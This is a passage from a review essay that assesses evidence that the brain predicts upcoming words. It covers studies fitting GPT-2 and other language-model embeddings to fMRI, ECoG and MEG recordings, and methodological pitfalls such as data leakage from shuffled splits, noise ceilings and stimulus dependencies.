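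With the two objectives weighted equally, the brain score rose by a little over 2% in frontal and parietal areas, with no significant gain in auditory areas. The retrained model still computes its hidden states from the words so far, so the gain can't come from leakage of later words. This makes it better evidence for long-range prediction than the 23%. It is also far smaller, but the two figures come from different comparisons and needn't match. The second objective may also have helped for another reason, such as making the hidden states carry more information about a passage's topic.

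### Differences between brain areas

Caucheteux and colleagues (2023) claim that prediction distance grows along a hierarchy in the cortex, from areas that process sound to areas that combine sounds into words and larger meanings. For each voxel in each listener, they found the distance at which the forecast score was highest, then averaged these distances within areas. The average was longer in prefrontal areas than in temporal ones. For example, it was 0.9 words (±0.2) longer in the inferior frontal gyrus than in the front of the superior temporal sulcus.

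They then kept the distance at 8 words and took the window from different layers of GPT-2. Deeper layers, which combine more context, worked best in areas that handle meaning, and shallower layers worked best in areas that process sound at an earlier stage. The best layer for the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, was on average 2.5 layers deeper than the best layer for Heschl's gyrus, where sound first reaches the cortex.

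To separate grammar from meaning, the researchers generated ten continuations with the same grammatical structure as the real one but different words. After "Great, your paper", for example, two continuations might be "remains so true" and "appears so small". Averaging the ten sets of hidden states keeps mainly their shared grammar. Subtracting that average from the real hidden states leaves what the researchers call the semantic part. The semantic forecast score peaked at 8 words and the syntactic one at 5.

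The researchers conclude that their data can't reveal a long-range syntactic forecast, so the brain might make one despite this apparent difference in range. With a distant window, the syntactic regression did worse than with no window at all, probably because the extra numbers added more noise than information.

With 304 listeners, an average difference can be much too consistent to be chance and still be tiny:

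| Finding | Size | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from adding words 2 to 8 ahead | 23% | Raises a brain score of 0.10 to about 0.12 |
| Gain from training GPT-2 on a distant target | A little over 2% | Raises a brain score of 0.10 to about 0.102 |
| Difference in best layer, angular gyrus against Heschl's gyrus | 2.5 layers | This GPT-2 has 12 layers |
| Difference in distance, inferior frontal gyrus against front of superior temporal sulcus | 0.9 words | About 0.35 seconds, with one scan every 1.5 seconds |

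The gain from future words is the only one of these effects I would call large by the field's standards. The difference in layers is moderate. The difference in distance is reliable but very small, which is a problem for the claim about a hierarchy because that claim depends on it. The average distances for temporal and frontal areas are nearly the same, so it would be wrong to conclude that temporal areas predict a word or two ahead while frontal areas predict whole sentences.

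Noise could produce some of this difference. If a voxel's curve were pure noise, its peak could fall anywhere from −10 to 30, and the peaks of many such voxels would average 10. Noise therefore pulls an area's average towards 10, which is further ahead than the overall peak of 8. Brain scores were highest in temporal areas, so the curves elsewhere are probably noisier and their averages more inflated. Caucheteux and colleagues left out voxels where the gain at distance 8 was not reliably different from the gain at distance 0, which removes flat curves but can leave noisy ones.

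Areas also differ in how much past speech they combine. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes an experiment in which people heard a story intact, reversed, or with its words, sentences or paragraphs in scrambled order. Auditory cortex processed information over short stretches, and parietal and frontal cortex over long ones. If an area combines many seconds of speech, its activity should change slowly, so its activity now will resemble its activity three seconds later, when the listener has heard the "future" words. Such an area could show a longer forecast distance even if it doesn't predict upcoming words.

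Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, used a different method to look for prediction along the same route. As someone listens, the changing pattern of activity in a brain area traces a path, which is easier to extrapolate if it is straight. The paths were most curved in low-level auditory areas and became straighter further up. That would make prediction easier in higher areas, but it doesn't show how many words ahead they predict. The method also infers curvature from how slowly responses change, so it doesn't avoid the problem of slow areas.

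### Surprise at five timescales

*Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales* (Schmitt, Erb and colleagues, 2021) reports another hierarchy that sounds similar. Thirty-four people in an fMRI scanner listened to about an hour of the novelist Herta Müller reminiscing in German about her childhood. Background noise as loud as her voice gave the listeners a reason to rely on context.

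The researchers trained two language models of an older type than GPT-2, called an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Each had five layers stacked on top of one another. In the ordinary version, every layer updates its memory at every word. In the other, a layer passes information up only when it detects the end of an event, so the higher layers change rarely. When Müller describes the grapes in a backyard, a low layer might hold that description while a higher one still holds the walk to her parents' house of which it is part. (The model finds its own boundaries, which need not be where a person would put them.)

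The researchers then made each layer predict the next word alone by switching off the other layers' contributions to the output. This gave five probabilities for every word, each of which was converted to a surprise value. A word might be surprising given the sentence but expected given the larger episode. The researchers used the surprise values in a regression to predict brain activity, along with measures of the sound, word frequency and other properties that might confound the results.

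With the event-based model, surprise at longer timescales was most strongly related to activity further up the cortex, from the temporal lobe towards the parietal lobe. In the left hemisphere, the peak for each timescale was about 12 millimetres above the peak for the next shorter one. The ordinary model did not show this order, and its surprise at longer timescales was related to activity only in small patches, if at all.

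Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the brain organises context by events. The orderly map supports this conclusion, but the overall fit to brain activity is less decisive. The event-based model did not fit any area significantly better, while the ordinary one fit better in early auditory cortex and the supramarginal gyrus. The two models were also about equally good at predicting the next word (12% and 13% correct) and at explaining how fast another 26 people read the same story.

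The study also tested how areas at neighbouring timescales interact. When surprise at one timescale was high, activity in its areas became more closely linked to activity in areas at the timescales just above and below. This would be expected under predictive coding, in which errors pass upwards and revised predictions pass downwards. However, the pattern appeared only in the left hemisphere, and the links were no stronger in one direction than in the other.

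A hierarchy of surprise is different from a hierarchy of forecasts. Schmitt and colleagues' five timescales all concern the same next word and differ in how much earlier text is used to predict it. Caucheteux and colleagues' distance measures how far into the future the window extends. A listener might need the whole last chapter to guess one word, but only "once upon" to guess the next two. An area with a long timescale of surprise may therefore predict no further ahead than any other.

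Surprise also depends on the word that arrives, so a brain can respond to it without having prepared a particular word. Schmitt and colleagues also examined entropy, which the model can compute before the word arrives, but it showed no gradient across the cortex. Their results are good evidence that areas use different spans of context to process a word, but don't show that some areas predict further ahead than others.

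A film study provides more direct evidence for a gradient in anticipation. Lee, Aly and Baldassano (2021), in *Anticipation of temporally structured events in the brain*, showed people the same 90-second clip six times during fMRI. On repeat viewings, activity patterns appeared up to 15 seconds earlier than on the first, and the shift was greater towards the front of the brain. Correlations between neighbouring moments in the clip can't explain the shift, because the clip was identical each time. But on repeat viewings people remembered what was coming, which is much easier than predicting the next eight words of an unfamiliar story.

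## Scoring the fit between a language model and the brain

The claims about upcoming words rest on brain scores, which can mislead even apart from the question of prediction. A score can be too high because information about the test data has leaked into the fitting. Even a sound high score doesn't establish that the brain and the language model have the same purpose.

Both problems affect one of the most cited studies in this field. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models on three existing sets of recordings:

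- fMRI from ten people who read short passages, one sentence at a time
- ECoG from five patients who read 52 sentences of eight words each, one word at a time
- fMRI from five people who listened to eight stories of about five minutes

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, did best overall, reaching nearly 100% of the highest possible score on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit the brain better (r = 0.44), but skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, was not related to fit. Even with random weights, before any training, GPT-2 XL averaged about 51%. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language.

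### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score any model could get. If someone hears the same story twice, the two brain recordings differ, and no description of the story can predict the difference. Researchers estimate the ceiling from how well repeated recordings agree. *Low-Rank Tensor Encoding Models Decompose Natural Speech Comprehension Processes*, for example, used five repetitions of one story.

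Schrimpf and colleagues divided each model's correlation by the ceiling, which was 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A score of 100% on the passages therefore means a correlation of about 0.32, or 10% of the variance in the signal. That could still be all that can be predicted, but the score depends as much on the ceiling as on the model. If the true ceiling were 0.40, the same correlation would score 80%.

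A ceiling based on repetitions also leaves out slow changes specific to one session, such as a listener getting tired. A faulty test can give a model credit for predicting those changes, so the model can approach 100% without capturing the whole response to language. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, 2025), a later study that Schrimpf co-wrote, used a larger and more rigorous set of tests and found that models still have room to improve.

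Ceilings can also differ from moment to moment. In the repeated story, the recordings matched each other most closely 100 to 200 milliseconds after a word began. If the brain score is lower before a word begins than after, this may therefore partly reflect a less repeatable signal.

### How shuffled samples leak information

Schrimpf and colleagues chose their test samples at random, so in a passage of four sentences, they might fit the regression on the first, third and fourth and test it on the second. This method assumes that the samples are independent, but they are not. People read these sentences eight seconds apart, and blood flow and attention change slowly, so brain activity for the second sentence resembles activity for the first and third almost regardless of the words. A language model's hidden states for neighbouring sentences are also alike, because the sentences share a topic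 and much of their context. The regression can therefore learn the signal around that passage and reproduce it for the test sentence.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) tested how high a score this leak could produce by itself in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They built a model that contains no information about words, the "orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model" (OASM). They gave each sentence a list with one entry for every sentence in the experiment, with a 1 for itself and a 0 for each of the others. They then blurred the lists within each passage so that the lists for neighbouring sentences overlapped.

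With two passages of three sentences, the lists might be:

| Sentence | List |
|---|---|
| Passage A, first | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Passage A, second | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Passage A, third | (0, 0.3, 0.7, 0, 0, 0) |
| Passage B, first | (0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0.3, 0) |

Suppose the test sample is the second sentence of passage A, and activity was 3 for the first sentence and 2 for the third. A regression fitted to those two sentences predicts about 2.4 for the second by interpolating between them. Now suppose the test set is all of passage B. Its sentences use only the last three entries, which were zero in all the training data, so the regression could not learn how those entries relate to activity. It makes the same prediction for every sentence in passage B, and the score is zero.

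With shuffled samples, OASM matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three sets of recordings. Hadidi and colleagues also fitted a regression with both models to measure how much of the variance explained by GPT-2 XL could be accounted for by OASM. For example, if GPT-2 XL explains 4% of the variance alone, OASM 3.5% and the two together 4.5%, then GPT-2 XL adds one percentage point to OASM. OASM therefore accounts for the other three of GPT-2 XL's four points, or 75%. In the actual recordings, OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance GPT-2 XL explained for the passages, over 50% for the sentences and nearly 100% for the stories.

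Some of this shared variance is probably a real response to language, since sentences in the same passage are about similar things. But with shuffled samples, researchers can't tell that response apart from slow drift.

Schrimpf and colleagues checked that their training and test sentences shared few words and word pairs, but brain activity can carry over between neighbouring sentences that share no words. They also got similar scores from a method with no fitting, which compares how alike pairs of sentences are in the model and in the brain. This doesn't remove the problem either, because neighbouring sentences can be alike in both.

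### Results that disappeared with contiguous splits

The remedy is a contiguous split, which keeps an unbroken stretch of data for testing. Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, whole sentences of the ECoG experiment, or whole stories. OASM's score fell to zero, as it had to. GPT-2 XL's score fell too but stayed above zero, so the language model does predict something real. Most of the comparisons between models did not survive:

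| Result reported in 2021 | Result with contiguous splits |
|---|---|
| Models of the GPT type fit the brain best | No consistent advantage over other contextual models |
| A model that fits one set of recordings well also fits the others | Mostly disappears once static embeddings are left out |
| Better next-word prediction goes with a better fit | No significant relation among contextual models, using each model's best settings |
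| Untrained GPT-2 XL fits surprisingly well | Position and number of words account for over 98% of what it explains |
| Contextual models fit better than static embeddings | Still holds |

Two clusters of models can produce a correlation between next-word prediction and brain fit. Static embeddings do poorly on both measures, while contextual models do better. The correlation is significant when the two groups are pooled, but among the contextual models alone, better predictors did not reliably fit the brain better.

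Leakage can also change which layer looks best. For the passages, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled samples, while its middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across all 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens of a sentence. A study that uses shuffled samples to find the most "brain-like" layer could rank the layers in nearly the reverse order.

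A scan covers a whole sentence, but a language model has a hidden state for every token. Schrimpf and colleagues introduced another bias by using only the hidden state of the last token, which in the passages was always a full stop. In 51% of comparisons, GPT-type models then scored significantly better than models that read in both directions, even with contiguous splits. The figure fell below 10% when Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the hidden states of all the tokens.

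Nastase (2025), in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, agreed with the criticism of shuffled samples but warned against applying it to the whole field. The three sets of recordings are small and rather unusual, and larger studies with contiguous splits have found that models that predict the next word better also fit brain recordings better. In the published version of their reanalysis, Hadidi and colleagues reported that only one of 28 studies of other recordings used shuffled samples.

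Nastase also lists Goldstein and colleagues among the studies with contiguous splits, although their methods section describes holding out a random tenth of the words. The leak is probably less serious in their study. In the reanalysis, shuffling distorted the ECoG results less than the fMRI results, and arbitrary vectors, which are no more alike for neighbouring words than for distant ones, still predicted brain activity before word onset. Still, a contiguous split would have been safer.

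### Sentence length and position

A clean split between training and test data stops a regression from copying neighbouring samples, but a language model may still predict brain responses just because it carries simple information such as word position and word rate. To test this, Hadidi and colleagues built a second simple model from position and word rate. For the passages, it used each sentence's position in the passage and its number of words. For the ECoG sentences, it used only each word's position. For the stories, it used the number of words in each two-second scan and a signal that rises at the start of a story and then stays flat.

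This model did about as well as the contextual models on the ECoG sentences and better on the stories. For the passages it did only as well as static embeddings, so the researchers added GloVe to it. The simple models then accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, over 80% in the sentences and nearly all of it in the stories. Adding GPT-2 XL to them significantly improved the fit in about 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the 60 brain regions in the story data.

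*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the reanalysis, makes the untrained model's result much less puzzling by explaining how random weights can carry this information. Even before training, GPT-2 adds a different list of numbers to each token depending on its position. Its first layer also tends to increase the values in each token's list, so adding up the tokens of a longer sentence gives a larger total. A regression can read both position and length from the result, but neither is evidence about whether GPT-2's design resembles the brain's.

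Position may still be a meaningful predictor. In the ECoG recordings, activity rises from word to word through a sentence, and the researchers who collected them linked that rise to the reader building up the sentence's meaning. A position signal can predict the rise without explaining what causes it. Small data sets also favour small models. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers per token at each layer, and the larger passage experiment had only 384 sentences, so the regression may have missed some of what the model could contribute. With many hours of recordings per person, the gap between GPT-2 XL and the simple model might be wider.

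The same baseline matters for encoding before word onset. Words late in a sentence are often easier to predict because the preceding words leave fewer likely options. If brain activity also rises through the sentence, an analyst could mistake an effect of position for an effect of predictability.

### Choosing electrodes on the data later tested

Researchers rarely average a model's fit over every electrode, because many don't respond to language. If they use the same data to choose electrodes and to measure the fit at those electrodes, which is called double dipping, the average will be too high.

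If 1,000 electrodes record only noise and each is scored on 400 independent samples, the correlations will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The 50 electrodes with the highest correlations will average about 0.10 on those samples, but about zero on new ones. Although the model has predicted nothing, an average of 0.10 would look impressive beside the ECoG ceiling of 0.17.

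Schrimpf and colleagues avoided this when choosing brain areas. They used a separate task, in which people read real sentences and strings of made-up words, and kept the areas that responded more to the sentences. But Nastase points out that activity in areas with uniformly high responses to sentences may vary little from one sentence to another, and an encoding model needs that variation.

The same bias can enter when researchers pick a model's best layer, because one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers may score well by chance. Schrimpf and colleagues reported the layer that scored best on the test data, though they also checked the choice on separate data. For comparison, Hadidi and colleagues also selected layers on the test data, but they picked the best of 48 levels of blurring for OASM so that it had as many chances as GPT-2 XL. Their results were nearly identical when they made these choices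 on separate validation data.

Researchers usually score the fit with nested cross-validation. They set aside a test set, divide the remaining data again to choose electrodes, layers and penalties, and use the test set only for the final score. Any rescaling of the embeddings should also be based only on the training data. Nastase noticed that the preprint of the reanalysis had rescaled them using all the data, including the test samples. The published version uses only the training samples.

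### A good fit without a shared purpose

Even when the split is clean and the baselines are in place, a language model's success at predicting brain activity does not necessarily mean that the brain is trying to predict the next word, as the model is trained to do. Antonello and Huth examined this inference with fMRI from five people, who each heard about five hours of podcast stories. They tested the regressions on a story that they had left out of the fitting and played five times to reduce noise.

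For each of their 97 sets of word descriptions, they measured how well a linear regression could predict the next word from that set. Sets that predicted the next word better also tended to fit the brain better, with a correlation of 0.847. So the relation that vanished from Schrimpf and colleagues' recordings appears in other data, without shuffled samples, and still needs an explanation.

Antonello and Huth's explanation is that some descriptions of language are useful for almost everything, which their German translation result also illustrates. To measure this, they compressed GloVe embeddings into 20 numbers, keeping the information most useful for reproducing one of the 97 sets. They then tested how well those 20 numbers could reproduce each of the other sets, and repeated this for all 97. This measure of general usefulness correlated with brain fit at 0.864, which is not significantly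 different from 0.847.

If the brain represents some feature of language, a model that also represents it should fit better, other things being equal. The converse doesn't follow, so the brain may lack a feature that the best-fitting models share. Models trained to predict the next word may fit well because they have to learn a great deal about grammar and meaning, which a brain needs for understanding whether or not it predicts.

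Antonello and Huth acknowledge that correlations like these can't show which explanation is right. The 97 sets also come from only 14 systems, and many are different layers of the same system, so they are far from 97 independent pieces of evidence.

The other test compares layers within GPT-2, which avoids some of these problems. The ability to predict the next word rises almost steadily through the layers and is highest near the end. Brain fit peaks 60% to 80% of the way up and then drops sharply. In the smallest GPT-2, layer 9 fit the brain best. Adding layer 12, the last, to layer 9 explained no significant extra variance anywhere in the cortex, but layer 9 explained some variance that layer 12 did not. If an area represented next-word predictions in the way GPT-2's last layer does, adding layer 12 should have improved the fit there.

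This is good evidence against a simple match between brain activity and GPT-2's output, but weaker evidence against prediction in general. GPT-2 computes layer 12 from the hidden states at layer 9, so layer 9 already contains the information behind its prediction, in a form that a linear regression can't fully extract. The brain might also hold expectations in a form closer to layer 9 than to a list of likely words.

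Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, examined what the middle layers contain using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks hidden states into thousands of simpler features. They sorted the features by type. The features related to meaning recovered 94% of the best fit on their own, with whole stories held out for testing. That supports Antonello and Huth's explanation, although features related to meaning can also help predict what comes next.

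*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a model trained to fit the brain poorly while keeping its ability to model language. The model did worse than a comparison model on tests of linguistic skill. This suggests that brain fit is related to something broader than predicting text, as one would expect if it depends on generally useful features.

A good fit is an unreliable guide to mechanism in other fields too. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* generated artificial responses from each of 20 vision models, fitted all 20 to the results and found that the model that had produced the responses didn't always fit best. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to inferring that language models reason like people from the fact that the length of the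 models' reasoning predicts human response times.

None of this shows that the brain doesn't predict. Antonello and Huth say that their results are not evidence against predictive coding, and that fMRI may be too slow or too coarse to detect it. Some supporters would add that the brain predicts ideas rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find that plausible, but ask what measurement could prove it false. I think that is a fair question, because a high score is not evidence for a theory that is compatible with every pattern of scores.

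### Splitting data for probes

The same leak affects probes, which are small models trained to read some property from a language model's hidden states. Suppose a probe must predict from a hidden state whether "rabbit" will appear later in the text. A 200-token document can supply nearly 200 training examples, but they all come from one story, and neighbouring hidden states share almost all of their context. If a random split puts token 50 in the training set and token 51 in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the document and repeating the answer it learned in training.

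Hidden states from the same document share context, which is enough to cause the problem even though they don't drift like a brain scan. All tokens from one document should therefore go into the same set, as Hadidi and colleagues did with whole passages. Copies of a document and prompts made from the same template should stay together too. Researchers should choose the probe's layer and settings on a third group of documents and use the test documents only for the final score.

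## Running the same analysis on a signal that cannot predict

Even with clean data splits and sensible baselines, a brain score doesn't show why a word's embedding predicts activity recorded before the word. The listener's brain may have prepared for the word, or the activity may reflect only the words already heard, which are related to the next one. Schönmann and colleagues call such relations stimulus dependencies. Some involve meaning ("pine tree") or grammar ("he goes"), and others, such as "Sherlock Holmes", are specific to a particular text.

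To test whether dependencies alone could produce a positive result, they ran the same analysis on passive control systems, which are signals that carry the story but can't predict it, such as the sound of the narrator's voice. If a word's embedding also predicts the sound that came before the word, the method can give a positive result even though no brain is predicting anything.

### Replicating the result in MEG

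The researchers first repeated Goldstein and colleagues' analysis on two public sets of MEG recordings. In one, three people each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories (85,719 words), wearing 3D-printed casts that kept their heads still. In the other, 27 people each listened to four stories (7,745 words) for about an hour. These stories were read by a computer-generated voice that changed speed every few sentences, and a word list or a question interrupted them every three minutes.

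For the three long-term listeners, the researchers started with 100 locations in the brain's language areas and kept the 25 to 33 per person where GloVe predicted activity well in the half second after a word began. This selection isn't double dipping, because they were testing claims about activity before the word.

The first hallmark of prediction, encoding before word onset, appeared in both sets of recordings. GPT-2's embeddings scored highest, followed by GloVe and then arbitrary vectors. The second hallmark, stronger encoding before predictable words, appeared in all three long-term listeners but not in the group of 27. In the three, GloVe's scores before onset were on average 17%, 25% and 46% higher for words that matched GPT-2 XL's top guess, though the differences in correlation were only 0.004, 0.006 and 0.011.

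One of the three listeners had higher scores before words began than after, which, taken at face value, would mean that this person predicted words better than they heard them. In their published reply to reviewers, Schönmann and colleagues attribute the difference to factors such as noise and the different spans of time over which brain areas combine speech. They warn against concluding that a recording site with strong encoding before onset does "more prediction" than another.

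### Replacing the brain with word vectors and sound

For the first control, the researchers replaced the brain signal at each moment with the embedding of the word being spoken. For example, if every word in "You know my methods, Watson" lasts half a second, the signal is the embedding of "You" from 1.5 to 1 seconds before "methods" starts, and the embedding of "know" for the next half second. The regression then predicts these earlier embeddings from the embedding of "methods".

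It did so better than chance with both GloVe and arbitrary vectors in all three texts: the Sherlock Holmes stories, the computer-voiced stories and Goldstein and colleagues' podcast. With GloVe, it also did better when the next word was predictable. GPT-2's embeddings gave the same result, but they aren't a passive control because GPT-2 predicts the next word.

This control is limited because it predicts embeddings from embeddings of the same kind, whereas a brain study predicts brain activity from embeddings. The researchers therefore used sound as a second control. For each word, they averaged the energy in eight frequency bands and the overall loudness, which gave nine numbers. They then predicted these numbers from the next word's embedding, as they had done with brain activity. Sound is a sensible choice because listeners' brains must represent it in some form.

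| Signal predicted from the next word | Three listeners, Sherlock Holmes | 27 listeners, computer-generated speech | Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | Both hallmarks | Encoding before onset only | Both hallmarks (Goldstein and colleagues) |
| Word vectors | Both hallmarks | Both hallmarks | Both hallmarks |
| Sound | Both hallmarks | Encoding before onset only | Both hallmarks |

For the podcast, the correlations with sound were higher than those Goldstein and colleagues had reported for the brain. The researchers also found the second hallmark in the podcast's sound, but they did not use every word to test for it. Content words such as nouns and verbs came before 52% of predictable words but only 45% of unpredictable ones, and they differ from function words in length and in how much their sound varies. So the researchers drew smaller samples with a matching mix of word types,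 for example 857 predictable and 792 unpredictable words, and repeated the draw 100 times. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the comparison slightly different from the one Goldstein and colleagues ran on the brain.

A narrator's voice may contain traces of planning, because the narrator knows what comes next. People shape each sound partly in preparation for the following one, and they pronounce common words differently depending on how predictable the words are. These traces still don't justify the original inference, because they reach the listener's ear before the next word does, and a brain that merely registers what it hears will register them too.

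Antonello, in a commentary published with the study, calls this route to a positive result the "mirage" pathway. A listener who has heard "what's in a" has brain activity related to those words, which are themselves related to "name", so "name" seems to be in the brain already. Antonello describes the study as a reductio ad absurdum, because a sound recording can't predict but still passes the test, so passing it can't show that a brain predicts. Antonello contrasts the controls with Goldstein and colleagues' use of GPT-2's embeddings, which can contain information about future words. That contrast makes the original study look weaker than it was, since Goldstein and colleagues also found encoding before word onset with GloVe and arbitrary vectors. The controls matter because they undercut those results as well.

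### The computer-generated speech

Schönmann and colleagues see the exception in the table as support for their explanation. The makers of the computer-voiced recordings had designed the speech to reduce links between the sounds of neighbouring words. The second hallmark was missing from both the recordings and the listeners' brain responses. If the brain result came from prediction, it shouldn't depend on how the sound was made.

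The argument is suggestive, but there are more ordinary explanations. These listeners heard less than a tenth as many words as the other three, which may be too few to detect a difference of 0.01 or less. The sound measurements were also poorer. The recordings came without word end times, so the researchers averaged each word together with any silence after it.

The second hallmark did appear in the word vectors for these stories, so the dependencies between words were intact. A brain that passively encoded the meaning of each word should therefore have shown it too. Either the MEG data were too noisy to reveal it, or most of what MEG picked up before word onset was related to sound. The recordings are not enough to tell which.

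### How a brain that only listens gets a positive score

A small example shows how the mirage arises. Let one number describe each word, *x*₀ for the word being heard and *x*₁ for the next word, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that neighbouring words' numbers correlate at 0.3. Suppose also that the brain responds only to the word being heard:

*y*₀ = 0.2 *x*₀ + *e*

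Here *e* is noise unrelated to either word, and *y*₀ also has a variance of 1. The correlation between *x*₀ and *y*₀ is 0.2, which is this brain's score for the word it is hearing. An analyst looking for prediction would correlate the same activity with the next word:

corr(*x*₁, *y*₀) = 0.2 × corr(*x*₁, *x*₀) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

This brain predicts nothing, but the analyst would still report a correlation of 0.06 for encoding before word onset, because the activity came before the next word began. Over the podcast's roughly 4,800 words, chance correlations would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.014, so 0.06 would easily count as significant.

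The same arithmetic can reproduce the shape of the published curves. If words two positions apart correlate at only 0.09, the score two words ahead is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. The score therefore rises as the word approaches, which looks like a growing expectation.

A signal that cannot predict can also reproduce the second hallmark. A word is predictable because it is closely related to what came before. If predictable words correlate at 0.4 with their predecessors and unpredictable ones at 0.2, the scores before onset are 0.08 and 0.04. The predictable words seem more strongly pre-activated, but only because they correlate more strongly with the preceding words in the text.

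### Why residualisation fails

An obvious remedy is to remove the shared part from the embeddings. In residualisation, a linear regression predicts each word's embedding from the one before, and the researcher subtracts the prediction and keeps the remainder. Goldstein and colleagues' projection was a narrower version of this. In the example, the best prediction of *x*₁ is 0.3 *x*₀, so the residualised number is

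*x*₁′ = *x*₁ − 0.3 *x*₀

Its correlation with *x*₀ is zero. Its correlation with *y*₀ is zero too, so for this very simple brain residualisation works perfectly.

It works only because the brain in the example responds to nothing about the current word except *x*₀. Real signals carry more than that. English speakers often say "the" as "thee" before a vowel and "thuh" before a consonant. GloVe gives "the" the same list either way, so the list for "the" can't reveal which pronunciation the speaker used, but the next word can. Let *s* be a feature of the sound like this one, which correlates at 0.2 with the next word's embedding and at 0 with its own word's embedding. After residualisation,

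cov(*s*, *x*₁′) = 0.2 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.2

var(*x*₁′) = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91

corr(*s*, *x*₁′) = 0.2 / √0.91 ≈ 0.21

The correlation rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21, because the subtraction removed a part of *x*₁ unrelated to the sound. The score for a brain that encodes *s* while hearing it would likewise not drop.

The problem also arises with ordinary pronunciations. Removing the part of the "Holmes" embedding that "Sherlock" predicts leaves a list of numbers that is still distinctive and still follows the sound of "Sherlock", so the regression can learn to associate the two. Residualisation removes the linear relation between two embeddings, but the words remain related in the language, and so in any signal that carries the language.

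Schönmann and colleagues found this pattern. After residualisation, embeddings no longer predicted earlier embeddings, as intended. But they still predicted the earlier sound in all three sets of stories, and predicted it better for predictable words in the two sets with natural speech. Encoding before onset in the MEG recordings shrank but did not disappear.

This weakens a result from Azizpour, who used the same three listeners and the podcast recordings. Azizpour removed the influence of the previous eight words (about two seconds of speech) from each embedding. Encoding before onset hardly changed, and Azizpour concluded that correlations between neighbouring embeddings could not explain it. That is correct, but dependencies that don't pass through the embeddings still could. When a reviewer raised this issue about a related analysis, Azizpour agreed that some word co-occurrences inevitably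 remain and might explain the remaining signal.

The sound in the example also passes Goldstein and colleagues' last check, in which adding the current word's vector to the previous word's improved the prediction of earlier brain activity. The previous word's number alone predicts *s* with a correlation of 0, and the two numbers together predict it with a correlation of 0.21.

A reviewer of Schönmann and colleagues' study suggested testing whether the part of each embedding that the previous word predicts is as good as the whole embedding at predicting brain activity before word onset. If it is, dependencies probably explain most of the effect. Schönmann and colleagues found the idea interesting but warned that the whole embedding could do better even if the brain isn't predicting, because the rest of the embedding also predicts the sound.

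### Why removing repeated word pairs fails

Goldstein and colleagues also removed repeated word pairs, so that a regression on arbitrary vectors would have no recurring pairs to exploit.

Schönmann and colleagues kept only the first occurrence of every pair, which cut the Sherlock Holmes text to 43,670 words and the podcast to 4,110. Arbitrary vectors still predicted the earlier sound in all three sets of stories. For the Sherlock Holmes recordings, removing the repeated pairs barely changed the scores for sound and word vectors. The score for brain activity fell but stayed above chance.

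The regression can learn what tends to come before a word even when no word pair repeats. Suppose a story contains "the monkey", "a monkey", "that monkey" and "his monkey", once each. A short, unstressed word comes before "monkey" every time, so the regression can learn to predict a short, quiet sound there. If the test set contains "this monkey", the prediction will be right even though that pair was not in the training data. Words further back can also repeat. In "out of the house" and "out of that house", "out" comes three words before "house" both times, although the word just before "house" differs.

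Removing these patterns as well would soon leave something that is no longer natural language. Another reviewer suggested removing the sound from the brain signal before looking for prediction. Schönmann and colleagues replied that this misses the point, because the sound is an example of something that carries language without predicting. They don't claim that it contaminates the recordings. A brain could also passively carry grammar, meaning and much else, and removing the sound would leave these in the signal.

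### GPT-2's wrong guesses

Goldstein and colleagues' most persuasive evidence for prediction was that brain activity before an unexpected word matched the word GPT-2 had wrongly guessed. But a brain that processes speech without predicting the next word could produce the same match.

GPT-2 guessed "ocean" from the words "our story begins deep in the", so the embedding of "ocean" is related to those words, probably more closely than the embedding of "rainforest", the less predictable word that actually came next. In the earlier example, the brain encodes only the word it is hearing, with a score of 0.2. If that word's embedding correlates at 0.3 with the embedding of "ocean" and at 0.1 with that of "rainforest", the scores before onset are 0.06 for "ocean" and 0.02 for "rainforest". Once the listener hears "rainforest", the brain encodes it and the score for "rainforest" rises to 0.2. The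 higher score therefore switches from the guessed word to the heard word, which is the pattern Goldstein and colleagues took as decisive. The same would happen with people's guesses in place of GPT-2's, since people also guess from the preceding words.

This is still only an argument, because Schönmann and colleagues did not try wrong guesses on either of their controls, and apparently no published study has. The test would be easy to run, because the podcast's audio and its embeddings are public. For the words GPT-2 got wrong, one would check whether the embedding of the guess predicts the preceding sound, or the preceding word vectors, better than the embedding of the actual word does. If it does, the wrong-guess result is no better as evidence than the two hallmarks. Otherwise, that result becomes the best evidence for prediction in the podcast recordings. The word vectors would be the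 stricter control, because "ocean" is related to "deep" mainly through meaning, and nine numbers describing sound capture little of that.

### Is sensitivity to dependencies already prediction?

One reviewer questioned whether the distinction makes sense, because people learn the statistics of their language. If a listener's brain is sensitive to the fact that "Holmes" follows "Sherlock", that sensitivity may be what prediction means.

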